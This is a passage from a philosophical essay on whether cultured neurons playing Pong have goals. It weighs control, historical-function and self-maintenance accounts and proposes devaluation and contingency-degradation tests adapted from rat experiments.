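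However, someone who prefers a mechanical description could add a rule for how misses change the reflex. The shaking-up account of Pong supplies such a rule, and it also predicts recovery. To distinguish such a rule from a goal, an experimenter would have to create situations that call for something other than repeating whatever last worked. Levin gives the example of two dogs trying to reach each other through a fence with a hole five feet away, where each has to move away from the other first to get through. In Pong, an experimenter could put an obstacle in the paddle's path, so that it sometimes has to back away from the ball to get past. The experimenter could also let activity in a third region slow the ball, which would give the culture a completely different way to hit more balls.

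If a culture kept finding new ways to reach the same end, the mechanical description would have to be extended each time, while "it pursues hits" would stay the same. That would be strong evidence that the culture had a goal in Dennett's sense. Rosenblueth and colleagues require only that a system correct its errors, which the fixed reflex already does.

### Marbles, thermostats and mouseholes

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, and it gets there from any starting point. This looks like both persistence and plasticity, yet hardly anyone thinks a marble has a goal. According to Lee and McShea, Nagel answered that a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation, and the marble has no such parts. On Dennett's approach, saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds no predictive power, because gravity and the shape of the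 bowl already predict its whole path. Levin could put the marble at the low end of the continuum, with the magnets.

None of these answers rules out thermostats having goals. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works. Orseau and colleagues put it on a "knife edge", because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A culture with a fixed reflex is in the same position, since the rule "if the ball is above, go up" is about as simple as the goal "stay level with the ball".

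Supporters of the control view can accept that thermostats have goals, because they don't claim that a thermostat wants anything. But if a goal doesn't require wanting, it isn't very surprising that a culture has one. People who doubt that a dish of neurons could be trying to do something usually don't mean that it has less of a goal than a thermostat.

It's also hard to say which goal a system has. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when nothing comes out. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but its behaviour would look the same if it were waiting for a bird. Knowing that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't settle the question, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it wasn't crouching there for cream.

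*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar problem about whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese or just to stop being hungry. In Pong, hitting the ball always brought regular pulses and avoided random ones, so a rising score is equally good evidence that the goal was to hit the ball, to get regular pulses or to avoid random ones. An experimenter could separate these three goals by changing what follows a hit, but goals can always be divided more finely. That isn't a serious problem, because people's goals are often vague too. For example, someone who goes out for bread may not have decided what kind.

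### Whether goals depend on the observer

In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer considers and how plausible each one seems at the start. More data usually makes such differences matter less, but here that effect is limited. A device hypothesis can include a program that works out the best action for some goal. It then predicts exactly what the agent hypothesis predicts, and its only disadvantage is the program's extra length. Further observation can't increase that disadvantage, so the judgment may always depend on how heavily the observer penalizes complexity.

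*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) accepts this kind of dependence and treats describing a system by its goals as an optional perspective that an observer can take. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that contains a black hole instead of cheese. Every route ends in the black hole, so wandering at random gets the mouse there as well as any other strategy. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

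Critics are right that the label depends on the observer, but the predictions behind it don't. A neuroscientist and a philosopher who test whether a culture recovers after its controls are swapped should get the same result. The objection is more serious when the question is whether an outcome is the culture's own goal. It may be convenient to describe the culture as pursuing hits, but that doesn't show that hits matter to it.

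### Where the system ends

Before asking whether a system has a goal, someone has to decide what the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. This is easy for a torpedo, because its sensors, steering and connecting electronics are all inside one casing. When cultured neurons play Pong, the corresponding parts are divided between the computer and the dish.

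Which goal is plausible depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the cells alone, any goal it has must be about pulses. If it also includes the computer, its output is the paddle's movement, and "hit the ball" becomes a natural description of its goal. If the goal is supposed to be hitting the ball, the 1943 account supports including the computer, because the loop that corrects the paddle's errors runs through the computer.

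The control experiments showed that the neurons were necessary for the improvement, but not that the neurons alone had a goal. A thermostat needs its thermometer to work, but nobody thinks the thermometer alone has the goal of keeping the room warm.

A better approach is to disturb the system and see which part changes to compensate. The Pong software rescaled both motor regions towards the same target, so if many neurons in one region had died, the software would have made up some of the difference. We would learn little about the cells from that recovery. Swapping the two regions would be a fairer test because the software had no rule for undoing the swap, so any recovery would have to come from a change in how the cells responded.

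In the experiment that trained organoids to balance a pole, the computer did more of the correcting because it controlled the timing and location of the training pulses. The pulses may well have changed the organoid's responses, but if anything had the goal of balancing the pole, it was the organoid and the computer together.

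## The view that goals need a history or something at stake

A thermostat corrects its own errors, but the householder chooses the temperature it holds. Some philosophers conclude that control isn't enough to make a goal a system's own. One further requirement is a history in which selection or learning put the system's parts in place because of what those parts did. Another is something to lose, so that the system has to act to go on existing. A rat meets both requirements because its ancestors survived by eating, it has learned where to find food, and it will die if it stops eating. A culture that plays Pong may have a little of this kind of history, but it doesn't seem to have much to lose.

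### Functions that come from history

The historical account starts with functions. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up a pair of glasses, but only the first is its function. Larry Wright proposed a formula for the difference in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a later version of it. The function of X is Z if and only if

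- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

People don't have noses because noses hold up glasses, so Wright's formula correctly implies that holding up glasses isn't a nose's function. But the formula also counts some things as functions that aren't. If a man grips an electrified pole, the current running through him can stop him letting go. His grip then persists because it lets the current through, so by the formula, letting the current through is the grip's function. Wright accepted the problem and added that the consequence has to be a benefit.

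Ruth Millikan (1984) argued that an item's function is, roughly, whatever earlier items of its kind did that led selection to favour them. On this account, an item can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

Something can have a function without having a goal. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to do so. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) proposes an account of how learning gives an animal beliefs and desires, and so goals as well as functions.

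### Dretske on learning

In Dretske's terms, an internal state C indicates a fact F if, under certain background conditions, C occurs only when F is true. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a light is on.

1. A state of the rat's brain, C, occurs only when the light is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses.
2. The rat presses the bar while C is present, and food follows.
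3. As a result, C comes to cause pressing. It gains this control because it indicates the light.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light. It can also be wrong, for example if an electrode sets it off in the dark.

Desire comes in at the third step. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for a stimulus with the tendency to build such links when that stimulus follows. The rat's pure desire for food is its tendency to learn whatever brings food.

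This account gives a good reason to deny that a thermostat has desires. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, but it triggers the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired the house that way. In the rat, learning set the connections. A Pong culture looks more like the rat, since the experimenters chose the feedback but didn't set the connections. If those connections changed because regular pulses followed, the culture has a pure desire for regular pulses by Dretske's definition, whether or not it feels anything.

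It's less clear what the culture's internal states would represent. Dretske worried about a similar case, some ocean bacteria that can't live with much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to magnetic north and steer them down to the oxygen-free mud. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This is a mistake by the bacteria only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

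In 1986, Dretske argued that a creature's internal state represents a distant thing only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. The Pong cultures could detect the ball only through pulses from eight electrodes, so by this standard their states are at most about the pulses. An experimenter could test whether the cultures can learn a new way by signalling the ball's position through different electrodes halfway through training. If the same internal state came to respond to the new signal, that would be some reason to say it represented the ball.

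Millikan settles such cases by asking what must be true for the response to succeed. The bacteria's swimming helped them only when it led to less oxygen, so the magnet's signal is about where there is less oxygen. Moving the paddle up succeeds only when the ball is above it, so a trained culture's response to the "above" pulse might be about the ball's position. Even then, the culture could be using information about the ball to get a certain kind of pulse.

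Ludwig has two objections to Dretske. The first is that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour, because what people do when they think someone has insulted them depends on everything else they believe and want. This is a serious problem for an account of people, but less serious for a culture, whose response to "above" can only move the paddle. The second objection applies to both people and cultures. By the time C has the function of indicating F, it already causes the movement, so having that function can't explain why it does. C causes the movement because it indicated F earlier, during learning. Similarly, saying that a culture moves the paddle because it desires regular pulses may only be a short way of describing how its connections changed.

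### Garson on synapses

Millikan's theory requires copying, and synapses don't copy themselves. Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that copying is unnecessary. On his view, an item also gets a function if it survives where its rivals don't, and the function is whatever it did that caused it to survive.

Garson's main example is a 1960s experiment on kittens. Most neurons in one layer of a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If a newborn kitten wears a patch over one eye for a few months, most of them come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the patch comes off. The active connections from the open eye must have driven out the inactive ones from the covered eye. Lack of use alone doesn't explain the loss, because if both eyes are blind from birth, the neurons go on responding to both. On Garson's theory, the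 surviving connections acquire the function of carrying visual information, because that is how they outlasted the others.

Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when one neuron frequently activates another, even if no other connection weakens. Garson holds that strengthening without competition creates no new function and at most amplifies an old one.

Without this restriction, far too many things would have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness is a function of rocks. Garson replies that one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's, so the rocks are a collection and not a population. He finds it much trickier if the rocks lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. His answer is that each member of a proper population affects many others, not just its neighbours.

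The sand on a vibrating plate is like the scattered rocks, because a grain that settles pushes out its neighbours at most. On Garson's theory, a culture's connections would have to do more than settle to have functions of their own.

### What a trained culture's history could give it

In an imaginary culture, two connections, U and D, start near the electrode that signals "above". U leads to the region that moves the paddle up, and D leads to the region that moves it down. They are equally strong before training. Afterwards, U is strong, D has nearly disappeared, and the culture plays better.

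In a real culture, nobody knows which connections changed, because an electrode array records spikes, not the strength of each synapse. The score could also rise because the network bursts less, in which case there may be no connection like U that survived because of its effect on the paddle.

On Garson's theory, U would have a new function only if it survived at D's expense. The timing rule that Bi and Poo measured could have strengthened U and weakened D separately, in which case neither would have a new function. The kitten experiment suggests testing this by silencing U in some cultures during training while keeping D's activity the same. If D survived in those cultures but not in the others, U's activity must have removed it in the others.

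There may also be selection among whole arrangements of connections. The shaking-up account of Pong describes a crude form of trial and error, and Garson accepts trial and error as a source of functions. It's harder to say whether a single network's successive arrangements form a population, although the network can have only one at a time, so keeping one excludes the rest.

Suppose that U did outlast a rival. Its effects form a chain:

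1. U makes the "up" region fire.
2. The paddle rises.
3. The paddle hits the ball.
4. Regular pulses arrive, and random ones don't.
5. U stays strong.

All of these steps helped to keep U, so it isn't obvious which of them is its function. Biologists have the same trouble with genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that the antelope takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and so has more offspring. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects.

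The historical account probably gives U a function related to stimulation and not to Pong, though on a generous reading hitting the ball is part of that function. The Pong cultures that received no feedback hit plenty of balls and didn't improve, so hits alone apparently don't preserve anything. If regular pulses had followed the same activity without any ball, U would presumably have survived just as well. The hit is a means to the pulses in one particular apparatus, as pressing a bar is a means to food. If cultures learn by avoiding stimulation instead, U's function would be to stop the pulses, which isn't related to Pong either.

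Wright might not accept even this as a function, because he later required that a function provide a benefit. Nobody has shown that regular pulses benefit the cells. If they don't, a connection that persists because of the pulses it brings is rather like the man's grip on the live pole.

A function may or may not survive forgetting. If U is still there but temporarily fails to raise the paddle, it keeps its function and is malfunctioning, like the damaged pineal gland. If U returns to its original strength, the thing that had the function no longer exists. The Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game each session, so any function they gained from it may have lasted only that long. A function can be that brief, but a rat's interest in food lasts much longer.

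### Having to act to go on existing

On the self-maintenance account, a system's goals depend on what it needs now. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings. And it must regulate this activity according to norms that come from its own organisation. The paper uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases.

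A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of theirs, so they aren't actions. A kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm fails a different condition, because the mother is the one acting, even though staying warm is the kitten's own norm.

The authors also give an exact definition. A system is an agent in its dealings with its environment if:

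- it is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network
- it depends on certain conditions, which in turn depend on the environment
- it changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, similarly trace purpose to the way a living system's activity helps to bring about the conditions for its own existence. It does this through a network of parts that constrain what happens in the system and depend on one another. The heart, for instance, pumps the blood that feeds both the heart and the rest of the body. They think such closed networks are very unlikely outside biology, and treat simpler self-organising systems as controversial. A candle flame is presumably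 one of these, since it melts the wax that keeps it burning. Bich (2024) later revises this account in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, finding it too narrow because living things also control their internal processes and behaviour in order to survive.

The self-maintenance account may be more similar to the historical account than it seems. Some biological functions serve the next generation, such as the functions of what parents pass on to their offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports an argument by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez that the self-maintenance account can cover these functions only if it is extended across generations, and that it then has the same structure as Wright's account.

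Each neuron in a culture fits the account well, because it maintains its membrane, takes in nutrients and replaces its parts. But the culture as a whole is in the same position as the kitten, because its fluid arrives whether the paddle hits or misses. Nothing the network does in the game helps keep it alive, so on this account "hit the ball" isn't the culture's own norm.

However, Barandiaran and colleagues don't require the self-sustaining network to be metabolic. It could also consist of large patterns of brain activity, or of habits. Suppose that a certain way of responding produces hits, and the regular pulses that follow stabilise the connections behind that way of responding. This habit would then help to sustain itself, and every miss would put it at risk, even though the cells' lives would not be at stake.

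This possibility falls short of the definition. The habit would have to consist of several processes that keep one another going, and the culture would have to compensate when the habit began to break down. In the Pong experiment, the software, rather than the culture, detects a miss and responds to it.

### A dish whose food depends on its score

Connecting the nutrient supply to the game would put a culture's survival at stake, as well as a habit. At their early average rate, the human cultures would make about 45 hits over a full session, and at their later rate about 59. Suppose a valve released a little nutrient fluid after each hit, and the cells needed 52 hits per session to survive in the long run. A culture would then starve unless it improved and stayed improved.

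Hits would now matter to the cells regardless of what anyone thought about Pong. But the goal would be food, as it is for the rat at the lever, and hitting the ball would only be the way to get it.

But the definition also requires a culture in danger to change what it does in ways that help maintain it. If it played exactly as before until it died, the valve would have given it a need but no goal. A shortage of fluid would have to change the cells' firing in a way that made hits more likely. An experimenter could test this by cutting the supply for a while and seeing whether play improves. The experimenter could then deliver fluid after misses instead of hits, and a culture that regulated its own feeding should start to miss.

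Suppose someone ran a hundred of these dishes, and only the better players survived. On Garson's theory, this selection wouldn't give the survivors a function, because the dishes don't affect one another and so are like the scattered rocks. If all hundred shared one limited tank, each dish's hits would leave less for the rest, and the dishes might count as a population. The activity that kept a dish alive could then have a function even if the cells never responded to hunger, so the two accounts can disagree about the same dish.

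### A duplicate with no past

The best-known objection to the historical account is a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reproduces in part. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it can't recognise those friends, or anything else, because it never came to know anything in the first place.

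On the historical account, Swampman's heart has no function and his brain states represent nothing. Many people find this very hard to believe. Ludwig makes a similar objection to Dretske, arguing that if you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain your actions by your reasons for them.

Defenders compare goals to water. A liquid that looked and tasted just like water but had a different chemical make-up wouldn't be water. Similarly, Swampman might only seem to have beliefs and desires, because a shared history is part of what beliefs and desires are. This reply is reasonable for functions, since "what is this for?" often means "why is it there?", but it is less convincing for goals. If Swampman walks to the fridge, finds it locked and goes looking for the key, it seems perverse to deny that he wants something from it.

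If lightning happened to create an exact copy of a trained culture, the copy would play as well as the original and react to every test in the same way. On the historical account, only the original's connections would have functions at first, but the copy's would gain them within minutes if they also outlasted rival connections during play. More realistically, engineers may one day be able to set connections by making neurons fire in a chosen order. They could then give a culture that had never played the responses of a trained one. The new culture's past would help predict what it will do when its controls change, but only because of the effects that past left in its cells.

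The self-maintenance account has no trouble with Swampman, who gets hungry like anyone else.

### People on life support

A goal can be a person's own without serving their survival. Someone in intensive care who depends on a ventilator, a feeding tube and a dialysis machine may still want very much to see their daughter, even though seeing her won't keep them alive. Hunger strikers endanger their lives for a goal. So the fact that a pump feeds the culture doesn't by itself mean that the culture has no goals.

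Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer. They say that when a doctor operates on a patient, the operation meets the patient's norm although the patient isn't the one acting. The patient can still be an agent in other ways. They also say that an agent's identity has to be at risk "at the proper level", which needn't be the level of the body. A parent who never sees their child may lose part of their identity, even if machines keep the parent's heart and lungs going.

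The answer works for people because they have much besides metabolism that could be at stake, such as relationships, plans and habits. In a culture, the only obvious thing that could be at stake is its self-sustaining way of responding, if it has one. The historical account handles the patient's case better. The patient's failed kidneys still have the function of filtering because of what kidneys did for the patient's ancestors, and the patient's wants grew out of a life spent mostly off the machines.

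### From a cell's needs to a network's goal

A culture doesn't have goals just because its cells are alive and have needs. The kidney cells in the Pong team's control dishes had needs too, and nobody thinks the layer they formed was trying to do anything with the paddle.

The network's behaviour can also fail to serve the needs of its cells. Neurons need sugar and oxygen, and firing uses up both. A pattern of activity that raised the score could therefore harm the cells more than it helped them. If the pattern continued anyway, the cells' needs wouldn't explain it.

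A culture fed according to its score would need some counterpart to an animal's hunger, however crude, to connect its cells' need for food to what the network does. If a shortage of food in the cells made the network respond to the ball more accurately, and the extra hits fed all the cells, then food would be a goal of the network as well as a need of its cells.

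## What knowing the goal would require

A culture with some counterpart to hunger could have food as its goal without knowing that it does. Saying that a culture knows its goal is a stronger claim, and people who describe the Pong experiment often make it without meaning to. WNYC's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong*, the radio report in which Kagan talked about cells knowing the outcome of their actions, explains that the cells at first didn't understand the computer's signals and "had no reason to play the game". A listener could easily conclude that they later understood the signals and found a reason.

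"Know" could mean several things here, each of which would require something different from the cells. A culture might know how to hit the ball, or register that it has missed. It might represent the hit, or the result of the hit, as its goal. It might even be aware of pursuing that goal.

### Skill, failure and representation

Knowing how to do something doesn't require a description of it. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright. To know how to play Pong, a culture needs only connections that turn a pulse for "above" into slightly more spikes in the "up" region. Nothing in it has to represent a ball or success. On a generous view, the trained cultures knew how to play a little, since practice gained them as many as seven more hits per hundred balls.

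A tennis player who hits the ball into the net knows that something went wrong without needing a buzzer. In the main experiment, the cells' activity became less predictable after a miss, but this was probably a response to the random pulses rather than to the miss itself. When Kagan and colleagues ran sessions without feedback, the paddle still missed plenty of balls, but the entropy per spike did not change significantly at the matching times.

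Even without the random pulses, the cells could in principle have detected a miss. Fast pulses from the electrode that stands for "far above the paddle" mean that the ball has arrived and the paddle is in the wrong place. But nothing in this input indicates that hitting the ball is the aim, since an experimenter who wanted the paddle to dodge the ball could use the same encoder.

A goal representation has to stand for an outcome that hasn't happened yet and help guide what the system does. Suppose the regular burst after a hit sets off a characteristic pattern of firing across the dish. If a faint version of this pattern appeared while the ball was still approaching, it might stand for the coming burst. This is plausible, because cultures can pick up statistical structure in their input. But the pattern alone would only be a prediction, and a farmer can predict hail without trying to bring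 it about. The pattern would represent a goal only if the paddle's movement depended on it.

Kagan and colleagues made one observation that may point in this direction. In the caption to a video of the game, they remark that after a hit the paddle frequently moves to where the ball will return, even before the ball has reached the far wall. If this happens more often than expected by chance, the cultures were doing more than following the ball. But the remark comes without a count of how often the paddle went the wrong way. A culture that forecast the ball's path would be representing the ball, but it could do so without representing the hit as something to bring about.

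The usual evidence that people are aware of their goals is what they say. Psychologists can ask someone how strongly a button press affects a reward, and compare the answer with how often the person presses. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that the answers and the pressing may not match in people with that disorder. A culture can't answer questions, and whether it could be conscious of anything is a separate dispute. Rats can't answer questions either, but psychologists have found a way to test whether a rat acts on knowledge of the results of its actions.

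### How psychologists test a rat

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use a stricter definition of goal-directed action than the one that fits a homing torpedo. As *Translational studies of goal-directed action* summarises it, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the knowledge that the action causes the outcome and the outcome's current value. A rat that presses a lever because it wants sugar and knows that pressing brings sugar should press less once it stops wanting sugar, or once pressing no longer affects how much sugar it gets.

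Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the part about value:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned. The other half acquired an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing now produced no food at all.

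The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. More importantly, pressing the lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned then that pressing now brings something nasty. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

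A food also loses value when an animal has just eaten its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice drink one flavour of a nutrition shake for 45 minutes and then let them press the lever without any reward. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than after filling up on a different one.

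The other test breaks the link between action and outcome and leaves the outcome as attractive as ever. Psychologists measure the strength of that link as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior* (Hammond, 1980), 57 rats pressed a lever for water, and a program set the chance of water separately for each second with a press and each second without one. This allows an experimenter to reduce ΔP, the difference between the two chances, to zero without making a press less likely to produce water.

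A later version used two kinds of pellet. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats earned grain pellets with one action and chocolate pellets with another, and a press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet in any given second. The experimenters then added free pellets of one kind, say grain, with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. For grain, ΔP fell from 0.05 to 0. In a 20-minute session with the grain lever, a rat would get about 60 grain pellets whether it pressed constantly or never. Chocolate still came only from pressing. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals typically press less after this kind of change, which suggests that they track what their own action contributes.

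A habit fails both tests. In the standard account, a habit is a link between a situation and a response, strengthened by past reward. The sight of the lever triggers pressing without any representation of the food. Making the food disgusting therefore doesn't affect pressing until the rat presses and gets some. Free pellets change little either, because pressing is still rewarded as often as before.

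Value is more complicated than the 1981 result suggests. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, discuss earlier experiments in which a single illness made rats press less for sugar only if they had tasted it again before the test. The rats apparently had to find out that the sugar now tasted bad. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found an effect without the second taste.

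To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Straight after the session, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The other half got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight after the session did less of the final action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, a fresh taste of the sugar reduced the first action too. They conclude that an action close to the reward can weaken simply because the situation signals something bad, while an earlier action depends on a value the animal has learned by experience.

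### A version for a culture

An experimenter could try to change the value that a feedback stimulus has for a culture. The plan below copies the 1981 experiment but replaces the two foods with two bursts of pulses, X and Y, which have the same voltage and rate but are delivered through different electrodes.

1. *Train.* Each hit brings burst X. Burst Y arrives equally often during breaks in the game. A miss brings only a new serve.
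2. *Change the value.* With the game switched off, half of the cultures receive X followed by four seconds of strong random pulses. The other half receive Y followed by the same random pulses.
3. *Test.* The game returns, but hits and misses bring no special pulses.
4. *Check.* X follows hits again, to see whether it still improves play.

The random pulses stand in for the illness. They must not follow misses during training, because a culture that had learned to avoid them could keep hitting the ball for that reason, whatever happened to X. Training would therefore have to rely on the burst alone. Nobody has shown that cultures can learn this way, since the Pong study added and removed the feedback for hits and misses together.

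The experimenter could instead break the link between action and outcome by delivering X after every miss as well as every hit. The table shows what should happen if the hits come from a reflex that existed before training, a habit that training created, or a represented goal.

| Source of the hits | X loses its value, no feedback in the test | X follows misses as well as hits |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | No change | No change |
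| Habit | No change | No immediate change, perhaps a slow decline |
| Represented goal | Fewer hits from the first balls | Fewer hits once the culture has picked up the new arrangement |

The devaluation test cannot distinguish a reflex from a habit, but a habit appears only with training, so the culture's history can tell them apart. The slow decline in the last column can occur even if no part of the culture represents an outcome. If a burst strengthens whichever connections were just in use, bursts after misses will gradually strengthen bad play and lower the score. Devaluation avoids this problem because the test comes before any new feedback, so it's the better test to run first.

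A drop in the score after devaluation could still have a simpler cause than knowledge. During training, the pulses for an approaching ball come just before X, so the cells might link those pulses to X. If X has since become linked to disruption, the approaching ball could now disrupt the cells' activity and make the culture miss more often. This resembles what Balleine and colleagues found for actions close to the reward, and in Pong every useful movement comes within seconds of the hit. The score would then fall even though the culture had not linked its own activity to X. Only a culture that also responded when X stopped depending on hits would show sensitivity to the effects of its own activity.

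The experiment would also need a large sample. Suppose that losing the goal would erase everything a trained culture of human neurons had gained, so that it hit 39 per cent of balls instead of 46. An experimenter would need about 800 balls in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Without the pauses after misses, a ball would reach the paddle roughly every five seconds, so a five-minute test would include about 60 balls and each group would need about 13 cultures. This calculation treats the balls as independent, which they probably aren't. Detecting a drop half as large would require four times as many balls.

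Timing is also difficult, because the Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game in every session. The change in value would have to happen within minutes, before the skill faded.

### What value could mean in a dish

When a rat has an aversion to a pellet, it leaves the pellet in the bowl. The experimenter can see that the food has lost its value without measuring lever presses. A culture doesn't consume its pulses, so the experimenter has to define value in some other way.

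Value could be defined as the power to reinforce. Burst X has value for a culture if activity that brings X becomes more frequent, and the experimenter could measure this in a separate task, with different electrodes and no ball. After X loses its value, it should no longer strengthen new activity in that task. This test would avoid the circularity of inferring X's value from the same score that the value is supposed to explain. But the definition would reduce value to an effect on learning, and some people will feel that it leaves out wanting.

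The absence of stimulation is another candidate. In Masumori and colleagues' experiments, small cultures took less and less time to produce a response that stopped the pulses. When the pulses came at random instead, their reaction times didn't settle at a low level. If the cultures were seeking quiet, an experimenter could try giving them hours of it before the test, as others let a mouse drink its fill. But it isn't clear that a culture can be sated with quiet, since one might expect these cells to have had plenty already after weeks of near-silence.

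In a computer program, value can be completely explicit. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes a simulated agent that chooses between a left and a right exit. The agent has a "goal observation", the view it is supposed to reach. The researchers imitated devaluation by switching the goal observation from the left exit's view to the right exit's. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps before the switch changed their behaviour at once, while those trained for longer were more likely to keep to the old route.

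So value doesn't have to involve feeling, and a fairly simple program can pass the devaluation test. But the researchers could run the test only because they had built the goal observation and knew where to find it. A culture may not have an equivalent, and if it does, nobody knows which cells or synapses would hold it.

When devaluing an outcome doesn't change behaviour, the subject may be acting out of habit or may still want the outcome. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), 107 students pressed keys for money, and the experimenters then changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Continuing to press for that outcome looked like habit, but it was more common among students for whom the change had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same relation when they reanalysed earlier experiments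 that had used food. An outcome's value can therefore fall on average across a group while some individuals still want it.

The same mistake would be easy to make with neurons. A culture that kept hitting the ball after the change might be acting on habit, or X might be just as valuable to it as before. Researchers therefore have to run the check in the last step of the protocol on each culture separately.

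### What experimenters have done so far

Nobody seems to have run a devaluation or contingency-degradation experiment on a culture of living neurons or an organoid. Searches of PubMed, preprint archives and the wider web found none.

Researchers do use the term "goal-directed" for such tissue, but in a looser sense. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, describes the pole-balancing experiment, and UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced the result in the same terms. The researchers compared 15-minute cycles with no training signals, random signals, or signals chosen by an algorithm. The cycles without signals are a little like a test with feedback withheld, but nobody had changed the value of the signals beforehand. A difference in balancing time therefore shows that the signals affected performance, but it can't show whether anything in the organoid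 represented a balanced pole. Yaron and colleagues likewise use "goal-directed" for simulated networks that controlled an artificial creature and learned to keep it inside a target area.

The comparison by Masumori and colleagues comes closest to a contingency test. It shows that learning depends on a link between the response and the end of the pulses. A habit also needs that link while it is forming, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a habit from a goal. To distinguish them, the experimenters would have to train a culture until it reliably stopped the pulses and only then make the pulses stop at random.

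### Whether the standard is too high

A defender of the cultures could object that this test is too demanding. Biologists call bacteria goal-directed without checking whether they would stop swimming towards food that had lost its value. Many human skills might also fail the test. A fast typist who is told that the E key will now delete the whole document will probably still hit it within a sentence or two.

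Evidence from people supports this objection less than one might expect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing began to make the reward less likely. People who had practised for three days cut back on pressing as much as people with less practice. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that even in animals, many actions remain sensitive to the outcome's value after long training.

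Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention experiments in which people fell back on habits when they had to respond very quickly, although the same people acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. Similarly, the typist knows what the E key now does and would avoid it if given a moment. So failing the test once doesn't show that a system lacks the knowledge. But the system does have to pass under some conditions, and nobody has found any in which a culture passes.

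I think the objection is right about having a goal and wrong about knowing it. On the control view, a bacterium or a culture can have a goal without passing Dickinson and Balleine's tests. But hardly anyone would say that the bacterium knows what it is trying to do. If the culture has only a habit, "it has learned to move the paddle towards the ball" describes everything that happened, and there is no evidence for the further claim that "it knows that it is supposed to hit the ball". Kagan and colleagues are more careful in their paper than Kagan was on the radio. They write that the cultures responded to sparse sensory information about the consequences of their actions, which requires only that the input depended on what the cells did.

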